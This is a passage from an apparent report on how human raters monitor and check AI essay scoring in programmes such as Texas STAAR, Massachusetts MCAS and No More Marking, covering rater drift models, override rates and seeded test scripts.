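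## Reports from working scoring programmes

Until an exam board runs a trial of that kind, the public records of working programmes are the best guide to what raters do alongside an AI. Texas uses scoring software for the written answers in its state school tests, STAAR, and Massachusetts uses it for the essays in its tests, MCAS. No More Marking, a British assessment company, uses both AI judges and teachers to compare pieces of children's writing.

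| Programme | Share that people score | Do they see the AI score? | What brings in a person | Published evidence on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, reading tests in English | At least 25% | No | Random selection, low confidence, an unusual answer, a score just below the next level, or a request | Agreement between engine and human, and between two humans, for each question |
| Massachusetts essays, grades 3 to 8 | 10% | Not stated | A routine sample, or an essay the software cannot score | A count of essays affected by a fault in 2025 |
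| Massachusetts essays, grade 10 | 100%, alongside one automated score | Not stated | Every essay gets one human score | As above |
| No More Marking | Some of the comparisons | Unclear | The company's own review of large disagreements | Overall agreement between AI and human judges |

### Blind scoring in Texas

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the system the state introduced that December. An automated engine scores every answer written in English. People then score at least a quarter of these answers, and their scores replace the engine's. People score all the answers in the Spanish version. The engine's developers program it separately for each question, using answers that people have already scored, and it is not an LLM like ChatGPT.

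*Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical report on its reading and writing tests, gives the fullest figures. People scored 28.2% of the 9.69 million answers. By the report's counts, about 9.6% of all answers went to people at random, 16.4% because the scoring engine had low confidence in its score, and 2.3% because something about the answer or its score was unusual.

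These scorers never see the engine's score, so they can't defer to it, and they practise the whole task of scoring. News reports often describe them instead as reviewing or double-checking the engine's work. About a third of the answers they score come from the random sample, which gives the state ordinary answers to compare with the difficult ones that routing selects.

Essays get a closer reading than short answers. Two people score each essay from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for language conventions, and the programme adds their scores together. It brings in an expert if their scores for either differ by more than a point.

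On the random sample of short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time, while two humans matched each other 84.8% of the time. On essays, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between engine and human scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, but the scores still differed by at least two points on 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the question and the criterion.

The engine did worse where its confidence was low, as it should if the routing works. It matched human raters on only 72.5% of the low-confidence short answers. Two human raters also agreed with each other less often on these answers (78.9%), and their exact agreement on low-confidence essays was about 12 percentage points lower than on the random sample. Like the experts who disagreed about the mathematics conversations, Texas raters often receive answers that are hard for anyone to score.

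The routine check has a gap because the engine gives a zero, with no human reading, to answers it classes as blank, too short, repetitive, mostly copied from the test, mainly in Spanish or a refusal to answer. These made up about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of third-grade essays. The random sample seems to exclude them too, because its size for each grade matches a tenth of the remaining essays. Most of these zeros are probably right, since an essay of eight words or fewer has little to score. But if the engine wrongly classed a child's essay as copied, no human scorer would see it.

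Soon after testing ends, developers reprogram the state's engine using that year's human scores. If the raters had become harsher, the engine would become harsher too, and the two would still agree. To detect such a change, the state would need to check the raters against an outside standard, such as essays from earlier years with known scores.

The workforce has also shrunk. The agency hired roughly 15,000 scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*. The remaining scorers may be as skilled as before, but the state would have far fewer available if it had to switch off the engine. The agency says that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people.

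### What rescoring requests measure

Texas districts can pay to have a person rescore a test. They asked for 2,758 rescores of reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). Rescoring in 2026 raised more than 13,300 scores, or about 21% of those submitted.

Much of that could be ordinary disagreement. In 2025, reviewers could raise a score but not lower it. Suppose two equally good raters differ on 35% of essays, and the second gives the higher score in half of those cases. A second reading would then raise 17.5% of scores, even though the first scores were just as accurate. In the 2024 data, two Texas raters differed on roughly 26% to 40% of essays, depending on the question and the criterion. Districts also choose which tests to submit, so the success rate should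 be higher than for a random sample.

A Texas court made a similar point in July 2025 when it rejected a lawsuit by several districts. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right (Longview News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025).

That argument is much weaker for the third-grade tests of 2025. Reviewers raised the scores on 85% of the roughly 450 that Dallas submitted, and nearly 40% gained at least four points out of a possible 10. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted received higher scores. A state official told another district that the discrepancies came from the scoring scale and the inherent variability in judging writing. Ordinary variability would hardly produce so many increases of that size, even among tests that districts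 had picked. The figures do not show whether the engine, the raters or something else was at fault.

The 2026 figures also do not show whether the engine makes more mistakes than people. Of the scores that reviewers raised, the engine had given 58% and people had given 42%. Since the engine scores nearly three-quarters of all answers, people's scores seem over-represented among the increases. But people score the difficult answers, and a fair comparison would also need to account for how many engine scores and how many human scores districts submitted.

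The state points out that scores changed for fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests. Most of the other answers never had a second reading, so this figure is not an error rate.

In December 2025, the Texas Education Agency began automatically rescoring essays when a student's total score was within one point of the next performance level. This rescoring affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8 in Northside, a San Antonio district, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). The agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that state law does not require automatic hand-rescoring of certain reading tests until 2027–28.

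Automatic rescoring directs human effort to scores near a boundary, where a small error matters most, but only to those below it. A student one point short gets another reading, while a student who has just crossed the boundary because of a generous error does not. If reviewers still cannot lower scores, rescoring can only raise results.

Districts' own requests for rescoring depend even more on what a new score could change. Some districts chose students who were two points below a level because the state had already dealt with those one point below. North East district submitted no tests after deciding that rescoring would not help its scores or its schools' ratings. Northside used a model to pick schools and submitted 60 more tests, three of which moved up a level.

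Rescoring can matter a great deal to a school even when the average barely changes. CBS News Texas's *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* describes a hand-rescoring of 4,300 tests that cost Arlington more than $170,000. Six schools went up a letter grade, but the district's overall rating rose by one point.

In a large correction in 2026, about 27,200 students gained credit after experts reviewed answers consisting of a word, number or short phrase, The Texas Tribune reported. The state might, for example, decide to accept "ferst" for "first". The engine had not scored any of these answers.

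### How Massachusetts found its error

*Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page last updated by the Massachusetts education department (DESE) in September 2025, describes how the state scores essays. In grades 3 to 8, software gives the first score, and trained people score 10% of the essays as a check. In grade 10, every essay gets one automated score and one human score.

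In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores did not fit the students' essays. The state had given schools time to report problems, and the teacher told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, then looked at three essays. She told Boston.com (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025) that one score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

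After the department learned of the problem, its contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. They resolved the problem by early August, and the department publicly confirmed the errors in September, after the Boston television station NBC10 reported them. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores. The department described the cause only as a temporary technical issue.

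The number of students is less certain. Boston.com reports an average of one or two in each of 145 affected districts, but if each student wrote one essay, the 1,400 essays came from about 1,400 students, or nearly ten per district.

The department says it learned of the fault during the period for reporting discrepancies. It does not say that the routine human check found it. Yet if that check covered a random 10% of essays, people should have scored about 140 of the faulty ones.

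Those 140 essays could easily have gone unnoticed among the about 75,000 that were checked. If the software and the human scorers normally differed by two points or more on 7% of essays, the lowest rate in Texas, there would also have been more than 5,000 ordinary disagreements. The 140 would hardly have changed average agreement. Someone looking for large gaps on individual essays should notice a machine score of 0 beside a human score of 6, but the gap would probably be missed otherwise.

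The fault may also have arisen after the check, for instance when one computer system passed scores to another, in which case the human scorers could not have found it. Without a fuller explanation of the cause, outsiders cannot tell whether a larger sample would have helped. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not yet be enough for high-stakes results.

The teacher had an advantage over any sampling scheme, because teachers know their students' work and can recognise a zero that makes no sense. But they are much less likely to question a mark that is off by one point.

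### AI judges and human judges at No More Marking

No More Marking uses comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and decides which is better. A statistical model combines many of these decisions into a score for each piece. In *The black box of AI assessment* (2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, look back on their first year of using AI judges.

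When choosing the better of two pieces, two people reportedly agree about 85% of the time, and a person and the AI agree 82% to 83% of the time. Guessing would produce agreement on half the pairs, so these figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.70 for two people and 0.65 for a person and the AI.

After each assessment, Christodoulou reads the strongest and weakest essays and the largest disagreements between people and the AI. She says most of those disagreements come from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. If she is right, the AI helps the company catch human errors, much as e-rater does for the GRE. But reviewing disagreements cannot find pairs of essays that the human and the AI both judged wrongly. The review would also be more convincing if the reviewer did not know which decision was the AI's.

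The company also split schools between AI and human judges in what it calls a natural experiment. The correlation between children's results in one session and the next was similar under both. This shows that the AI measures something stable, but that may not be the quality of the writing. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that software that measured only essay length would be highly consistent but would miss most of what matters.

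Christodoulou wants people to stay involved because students should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate. But the amount of human judging can vary widely within one project. In recent work with Australian schools, teachers judged the Year 1 writing and AI judged the writing of older year groups. Teachers get no practice from the judgements the AI makes for them.

### What teachers say and what software records

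Classroom teachers have more freedom than exam raters and are harder to observe. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried an AI grading platform. The teachers created 58 assessments in 33 classrooms, and students submitted 936 pieces of work.

The teachers said they valued the AI's written comments but distrusted its scores. One reported that the AI had marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although the assessment was worth 10 points. Another said it took points off for things not in the rubric. Of the 13 teachers who completed a survey, 18% (about two) called the feedback incorrect or misleading.

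The platform's logs show that in the median classroom the AI graded 92% of the submitted work. Teachers or students could start the AI grading, and teachers then reviewed the results and returned their own grades, so the 92% is not the share of AI marks that teachers accepted. The researchers recorded assignments, submissions, resubmissions and whether teachers used the platform to return feedback, but they do not report how many marks teachers changed or how long teachers spent on each piece.

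Tian and colleagues conclude that teachers fitted automation into their classroom practice rather than simply deploying it. The interviews support this, but the logs cannot confirm it. A teacher who distrusts AI scores might check every one, or only complain about the obvious mistakes and let the rest through. The teaching assistants in the Michigan trial said the AI saved them time, but their logs showed almost no difference, so self-reports about checking also deserve caution.

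Students did some of the checking. One English teacher said students had asked whether a low grade was right, because it came with such positive comments.

Teachers can also adapt to the software instead of checking it. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that some teachers use AI to score practice essays so that students learn what will be evaluating them. She thought she had done so once herself. If that becomes common, teachers' idea of a good essay could shift towards what the software scores highly, and their agreement with it would be weaker evidence of its accuracy.

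### Missing failures and missing measures

The Massachusetts fault became public because a teacher noticed a mistake, the district pursued it and a television station reported it. A fault that gave 1,400 students one extra point might have drawn no complaint. Public records therefore over-represent errors that are large, harmful to the student and easy for outsiders to see.

Programmes also decide which of their problems to publish, and No More Marking sells the service whose results it reports. The Texas agency says that if the engine does not match human scoring closely enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers. It does not say in the statement how often this has happened. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that he worries about monitoring over time because "People stop checking."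 Regularly publishing the number of pauses would help show whether he is right.

A low rate of complaints is poor evidence of accurate scoring, because requests for rescoring also depend on awareness and cost. Texas districts made 23 times as many requests in 2026 as in 2024, a rise that Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed to greater awareness among superintendents. A rescore costs $50 if the score stays the same, and a Dallas principal doubted that parents at his school, most of them on low incomes, would take that risk. Comparisons over time will also become harder when three shorter tests that adapt to each student's answers replace STAAR in 2027–28, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026).

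None of these accounts gives a catch rate (the share of wrong AI scores that people detect) or raters' unaided accuracy against an expert reference. The ordinary scoring queue in Texas could not produce a catch rate, because its raters do not check AI scores.

The Texas figures for agreement between two people come closest to a check on rater skill, because both people score blind, but they would not reveal a shift that all the raters shared. Texas and Massachusetts also require scorers to pass a qualifying test on answers with known scores before they begin. Each state should therefore already have a blind result for every scorer from the start of the season, which it could compare with any later test.

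## Monitoring raters from routine scoring records

A programme that checks its raters only with occasional blind tests may not discover a problem until months after it starts. Routine scoring records, which accumulate daily, can show early on that a rater has become harsher, faster or more willing to accept AI scores. They can show a loss of accuracy only if some of the essays have reference scores, and they are evidence of the rater's unaided skill only where she scored blind.

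### What to record for each response

For each response and criterion, the programme should store the rater, the date and the items in the table. The software should add a new line for every change instead of overwriting the old score, because a database that holds only the final score is of little use for monitoring raters.

| What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The blind score, if the rater gave one | Measuring unaided accuracy and how far the AI score moved her |
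| The AI score and the exact model version | Counting overrides and separating a change in the AI from a change in the rater |
| The final score | Comparing the reported mark with the AI score and the reference score |
| Time spent with the response open | Finding approvals that were too quick for reading |
| The order in which she saw the response, the AI score and any explanation | Telling blind scores from verified ones |
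| Any later adjudication, and whether the adjudicator had seen earlier scores | Supplying a reference score |
| Why the response reached her (random sample, routing, appeal) | Comparing like with like |

The programme should keep the AI's score as well as the model's name, because it may not be able to run an old model again. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 12 LLMs to score essays, and one model's provider withdrew access to it partway through the study.

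A very short scoring time can rule out a careful reading, but a longer time doesn't confirm one, because a rater who took four minutes may have been reading closely or taking a phone call.

Each response's position in the queue is also worth storing, because raters tend to score an essay higher after a poor one. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes a 1984 study by Hughes and Keeling in which 156 college students scored school essays. Giving them model essays for comparison did not remove the effect.

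### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose experts supply reference scores for a random sample of 400 essays that one rater verified last month. The AI score was right on 340 and wrong on 60.

| What the rater did | AI score right | AI score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the AI score | 331 | 27 |
| Changed it to the right score | – | 24 |
| Changed it to a wrong score | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 340 | 60 |

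She changed 42 scores, so her override rate is 10.5%. Her catch rate is 55% if any change to a wrong score counts as a catch (33 of 60), but 40% if only a change to the right score counts (24 of 60). Her false correction rate is 2.6% (9 of 340). She made 24 changes from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong, so her review reduced the number of wrong scores by 15, from 60 to 45.

If she had saved a blind score before seeing the AI's, the programme could do the same count on her own scores. Suppose 300 of her 400 blind scores were right, so her unaided accuracy was 75%. After seeing the AI scores, she corrected 40 of her 100 errors and changed 12 of her 300 right scores to wrong ones, for a net gain of 28 right scores.

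Both counts need reference scores for a random sample. If a programme adjudicated only the scores that raters changed, which many will find cheaper, it would never find the 27 wrong scores that this rater accepted. Every wrong AI score in the adjudicated set would be one she had changed, so her catch rate would appear to be 100%.

The adjudicator should also work blind. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) examined 5,500 checks on 567 raters who marked A-level exams in England in 2003. In about half the checks, raters marked photocopied scripts for which the principal examiner had set the correct marks. In the rest, supervisors re-marked scripts and could see the rater's mark as they did so.

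On papers with detailed mark schemes, the raters' marks typically differed from the principal examiner's by 1.4 percentage points and from the supervisors' by 1.0 point. On papers that called for one overall judgement, the gaps were 2.7 and 2.0 points. Seeing the raters' marks very likely influenced the supervisors, but this may not explain the whole difference, because the two systems used different scripts and raters chose which of their own scripts to send in.

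The same data show how raters on a team can come to share an error. On the photocopied scripts, differences between training teams accounted for 16% of the variation in accuracy that the type of mark scheme did not explain, while differences between raters within a team accounted for 6%. Baird and colleagues suggest that supervisors had created local scoring cultures. A supervisor who checks her own team's marks is unlikely to notice a mistake that the whole team has picked up from her.

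### Separating a harsh rater from weak essays

If a rater's average score falls, she may have become harsher or received weaker essays. Random assignment, which ETS recommends, makes her essays comparable with her colleagues'. It doesn't help if the whole group of raters has changed, or if routing sends different kinds of work to different raters.

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, estimates these influences together. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, it states that:

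log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability of score k. The candidate's ability is θ, the item's difficulty is δ, the rater's severity is ρ, and τ_k is the difficulty of the step up to score k. All four are on the same logarithmic scale, in units called logits.

Suppose a candidate's ability is 1.5, the item's difficulty is 0.4, the rater's severity is 0.3, and the difficulty of the step from a 2 to a 3 is 0.8. The right-hand side is zero, so a 3 is exactly as likely as a 2. If the rater's severity rises to 0.8, the right-hand side becomes −0.5 and the odds of a 3 against a 2 drop to e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Among similar essays that she scores 2 or 3, the share getting a 3 falls from 50% to 38%.

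To track drift, the programme lets each rater r have a different severity in each period t:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − ρ_rt − τ_k

In the model, only the differences between the terms affect the scores. If every rater became 0.5 logits harsher in May, the scores would look the same as if every candidate in May were 0.5 logits weaker. The May scores alone are therefore not enough to tell which happened.

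Linking scripts make it possible to separate changes in rater severity from changes in candidate ability. These are essays that raters score in both periods, and the model assigns each one the same ability both times because the writing hasn't changed. Suppose ordinary scores fall by the equivalent of 0.5 logits between April and May, while scores on the linking scripts fall by the equivalent of 0.2. The raters have then become 0.2 logits harsher, and the other 0.3 comes from weaker candidates. This works only if raters score the linking scripts blind and do not recognise them.

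*The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes this approach in a state's reading and writing tests, with about 1,200 students from one year and 2,000 from the next. Researchers had the first year's answers scored again and used the new scores to adjust for rater effects before placing the second year's scores on the first year's scale.

Linking two years instead through raters whom the programme believes to be stable is risky. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, and so were hard to predict from one year to the next.

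Severity is also only one part of scoring skill. In Park's simulations, changes in severity had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into score categories, but changes in raters' ability to tell good essays from poor ones had a larger effect. Park's model can adjust for each rater's severity, so severity probably affects results more in a programme that reports raters' scores unadjusted. Even so, a programme looking for lost skill should track the size of each rater's errors as well as their direction.

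### How much raters drift without AI

The classic studies of drift come from programmes without AI assistance. Park reports that Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied 16 raters who scored the work of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. They fitted the Rasch model separately for each day and found significant differences in severity between raters, and in the same rater from day to day.

Feedback has had limited success in preventing this. Hoskens and Wilson (2001) gave scoring leaders estimates of their raters' severity during five successive periods. The raters seemed to move closer to the average, but a controlled test did not confirm that the feedback worked.

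Correcting scores afterwards works only with recent estimates of each rater's severity. Park describes work by Harik and others (2009) on a clinical skills exam, where adjusting for severity helped within one or two months. Adjustments that used estimates from five or six months earlier were ineffective or made the scores worse.

Other results are more reassuring. Leckie and Baird's *Rater effects on essay scoring* (2011) found very little change in accuracy over the marking period in national exams in England, according to Baird and colleagues. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that drift over several administrations changed students' results by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. The company has a commercial interest in this result because it scores tests. The small total could also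 hide larger changes that offset each other, since essay scoring became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Individual raters can vary from day to day while the average for a large group barely changes, and a rater can go from slightly generous to slightly harsh while her errors stay the same size. The findings also mean that a programme that introduces AI would have seen some drift without it.

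### The AI as another rater

Recent research has applied the Rasch model to the AI itself. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model separately to people's and LLMs' ratings of summaries. *Rating the Raters* (2026) first uses human ratings to calibrate a scale of hatefulness in online comments, then places LLMs on it. All the LLMs flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. Calibrating on people first suits a scoring programme, because blind human scores then set the scale and the AI cannot shift it.

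Sunkavalli tested whether an AI rater's severity stays constant when its provider releases a new version. His main set was 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The 12 LLMs' scores correlated almost equally well with the human scores, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.56. But one model averaged 30 points above the human scores and another 189 points below. Correlation measures whether two raters rank essays similarly, so it can't show whether one of them gives consistently lower scores.

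All five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a change in severity. Scores fell by 133 points on average from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. If a school's essays had been equally good each year, the Claude update would have made writing standards appear to fall sharply.

In a later, exploratory analysis, Sunkavalli calculated that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. Running such a set on a schedule takes few resources and also helps monitor raters. When a rater's overrides double in the week of an update, the programme can check whether the AI changed before it questions the rater.

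These three papers provide a way to measure the AI's drift, which a programme must do before it can interpret how its raters respond to AI scores. None of the papers follows people who score with AI help.

### Rescoring old scripts

The best routine test for drift among human raters is to slip old essays into the current queue. The fictitious ETS programme rescores 2,000 essays a year this way, with at least 25 at every score, and applies its quarter-point limit to each score separately.

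Some of these comparisons can raise a false alarm. On a scale that starts at 1, an essay that originally received a 1 can only stay the same or go up. If 70 of 100 such essays get a 1 again and 30 get a 2, the new average is 1.30, which is over the limit, although ordinary disagreement between raters could produce it. Essays with the top score will tend to fall for the same reason. If raters were becoming more lenient, scores in the middle of the scale would rise too.

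Sunkavalli faced a similar problem when he compared the models' severity on weak and strong essays. His solution would work here if two people originally scored each essay. The programme can group the old essays by the first rater's score and then compare the new scores with the second rater's. An unusually low first score then affects which group an essay joins, but not the score compared with the new one.

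The number of essays determines whether the result applies to one rater or only to the group. Suppose raters who rescore an essay normally give it the same score 70% of the time and otherwise differ by one point, equally often in each direction. The average change across 100 essays then has a margin of error of about 0.11 points, so a shift of a quarter of a point would be detectable. For one rater who rescored ten essays, the margin is 0.34 points, and the same shift could easily be due to chance.

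If a programme uses AI, raters should rescore essays without seeing an AI score, and the original raters should not have seen one either. For many programmes, this means using essays scored before they adopted the AI. Raters can easily recognise old essays if this year's candidates answered different questions. In that case, ETS suggests looking for drift by comparing ratings with other evidence, such as scores on the multiple-choice section.

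A difference between old and new scores does not prove that the new ones are worse. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues described "criteria drift" among people grading LLM outputs, who needed criteria before they could grade but changed their view of what the criteria should be as they graded more outputs. Examiners start with a fixed rubric, so they have less room to change the criteria, but their interpretation of a phrase such as "well-supported argument" can still change after a few hundred essays.

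The reference scores may therefore need checking too. One of ETS's fictitious programmes reviews its pre-scored answers every quarter. If fewer than 60% of raters give an answer exactly its consensus score, or at least 3% give a score far from it, an expert looks at the answer again. The raters may have misread the rubric, or the consensus score may be wrong or out of date. If the expert revises the consensus score, the programme should recalculate earlier results against the new one, because otherwise the revision will look like a sudden change in every rater.

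### A chart that adds up small changes

Weekly results for one rater are noisy, and a modest drift may never produce a week bad enough to attract attention. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures that keep going in the same direction:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

S_t is the running total after week t, starting at zero. The week's result, z_t, is the rater's average difference from the reference scores, divided by the random error expected in that average. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the total never goes below zero.

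Suppose a rater blindly scores 25 essays a week on a ten-point scale, and each essay has a reference score. Her scores usually match the reference scores on average, but the differences on individual essays have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the weekly average difference has a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2 points. In the table, harsh scoring counts as positive, k is 0.5 and the alarm is set at 4.

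| Week | Average points below the reference | z | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.6 | 0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1.1 + 0.8 − 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 1.4 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.3 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 2.8 |
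| 9 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 2.8 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 3.7 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 4.4 (alarm) |

No single week is unusual by the common standard of 1.96, but the total passes 4 in week 10. From week 3 onwards, she scored about a fifth of a point too harshly on average.

With these settings, and normally distributed results, the chart takes about eight weeks on average to detect a steady shift of this size. It gives a false alarm for an unchanged rater about once in 336 weeks. A programme with 300 raters would therefore get about one false alarm a week, so an alarm should lead to a closer look at the rater's work and not straight to retraining. A higher alarm level would reduce the number of false alarms but delay the real ones.

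This chart detects only growing harshness. A second chart, with the sign of z reversed, would detect growing leniency. A third could track the average size of her errors regardless of direction, which would be more likely to show a loss of practice.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which might be tiredness, a new question or a misunderstanding that a short conversation can clear up. The chart depends on blind scores, because if the programme instead plotted how far her scores differed from the AI's, a more generous version of the AI released in week 3 could produce the same ten numbers.

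### Agreement after everyone has seen the AI score

Many programmes track how often two raters agree. One of the fictitious ETS programmes has two people score a random 5% of answers and investigates when the month's quadratic weighted kappa falls outside its historical range of 0.73 to 0.83. This check is sensible when both people score blind, but if both have seen the same AI score, agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

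In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect with 410 online workers, who labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions. The main experiment used 200 quotes from New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, each labelled by five people. Only some of the workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

The five people unanimously chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the software highlighted those labels in advance. At least three of the five chose the same label in 40% of cases without suggestions and in 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the software displayed the suggestions.

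The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones, was 0.47 against labels that people chose alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons.

The task was subjective, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements. The workers passed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without them. Trained examiners might be harder to sway. But the experiment shows why a programme can't use verified scores to judge the AI that proposed them.

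The Rasch model has the same problem, because it assumes that raters' errors on an essay are independent of one another. If an essay deserves a 2 and three raters accept the AI's 3, the model will overestimate the essay's quality and show all three raters as accurate.

### Three explanations for a falling override rate

Suppose raters changed 12% of AI scores in the spring and 6% in the autumn. The AI may have improved, the raters may have become more deferential, or they may have become less able to recognise errors. The table illustrates each explanation with one set of invented figures for 10,000 AI scores. In these figures, raters always enter the right score when they catch an error.

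| Situation | Wrong AI scores | Errors caught | Right scores spoiled | Override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2,000 | 1,040 | 160 | 12% | 1,120 |
| Autumn, better AI | 800 | 416 | 184 | 6% | 568 |
| Autumn, more deference | 2,000 | 568 | 32 | 6% | 1,464 |
| Autumn, lost skill | 2,000 | 480 | 120 | 6% | 1,640 |

In the first autumn case, the raters behave as they did in the spring and the final scores are much better. In the case of deference, they can distinguish right from wrong scores as well as before (a sensitivity, or d′, of about 2.1) but want more evidence before they object. In the last case, their sensitivity has fallen to about 1.5. The final scores in both these cases are worse than in the spring, but a manager who saw only the override rate could conclude that the AI had improved.

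If overrides fall suddenly on the day the log shows a new model version, the cause is probably the AI. Other changes can have the same effect. The Michigan teaching assistants overrode the AI far less on their second assignment, which the researchers attributed to clearer rubrics.

Reference scores for a random sample would fill in the other columns and show whether the AI had improved, but they would not show whether raters were deferring to the AI or had lost skill. Lower sensitivity could mean that raters have forgotten how to recognise a wrong score, or that they now skim essays because the AI is usually right. These raters all saw the AI score, so the records don't show how they would have scored the essays without it.

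### When the rater and the AI drift together

A programme might also monitor each rater by the average difference between her scores and the AI's. Every essay has an AI score, while reference scores are expensive. But if developers retrain the AI on recent human scores, as they do in Texas, the AI's scores and the rater's can shift together, and she will look stable even though her scoring has changed.

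A sudden change in the AI can also mislead. Suppose a rater would give an essay 6 without help, and the AI used to give it 6 too. An update lowers the AI score to 5. If she gives the AI score a weight of 0.6, her final score becomes 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6, or 5.4. Her score is now 0.4 points above the AI's, so comparing the two would suggest she has become more lenient, although she is giving lower marks and her own judgement hasn't changed.

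## Testing raters with planted errors and unaided scoring

To tell whether a rater is deferring to the AI or has lost skill, a programme needs two tests with known answers. In the first, it plants errors by inserting deliberately wrong AI scores, and counts how many the rater catches. In the second, the rater scores essays without seeing an AI score, and the programme compares her scores with reference scores.

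No exam board appears to have published results from planting wrong AI scores in live marking. The nearest evidence comes from seeded scripts in England's exams, false threat images in airport security and test sets for breast-screening readers. Only the seeded scripts involve examiners, and they test how examiners score, not how they check an existing score.

### Seeded scripts in England's exams

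Most exam boards that split scripts into separate questions for on-screen marking use a method called seeding. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) explains that senior examiners choose some real answers before marking starts, agree on a "definitive" mark for each, and set a tolerance. If the definitive mark is 6 and the tolerance is one mark, an examiner passes by giving 5, 6 or 7.

*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes how four boards run these checks. Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work. They arrive at times she generally can't predict, and she marks them without knowing they are seeds. The candidate receives the definitive mark whatever mark she gives, so the test cannot harm the candidate's result.

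An examiner whose marks fall outside the tolerance may receive guidance or retraining, or the board may stop them from marking. According to Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*, examiners who deviate too far cannot mark again until they retrain. At WJEC, a Welsh exam board, a stopped examiner discusses the problem with a team leader or the principal examiner, then marks more items before returning to live marking.

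The four boards' data included about 11.8 million seed marks. In physics, where most questions are worth six marks or fewer, examiners gave the exact definitive mark on about 95% of seeds in 2015. Agreement was lower on questions worth more marks. Dickens reports in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* that nearly half of English literature candidates did not get the definitive grade on a particular paper, because of inconsistent marking and the design of the tests. A tolerance that suits physics would therefore stop many competent English examiners from marking.

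Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics*, an update of the 2016 work, found that marking consistency stayed roughly stable between 2013 and 2017. A board with records like these already has a baseline for unaided marking from before its examiners saw any AI scores, which would be hard to reconstruct later.

### False threats in airport X-ray screening

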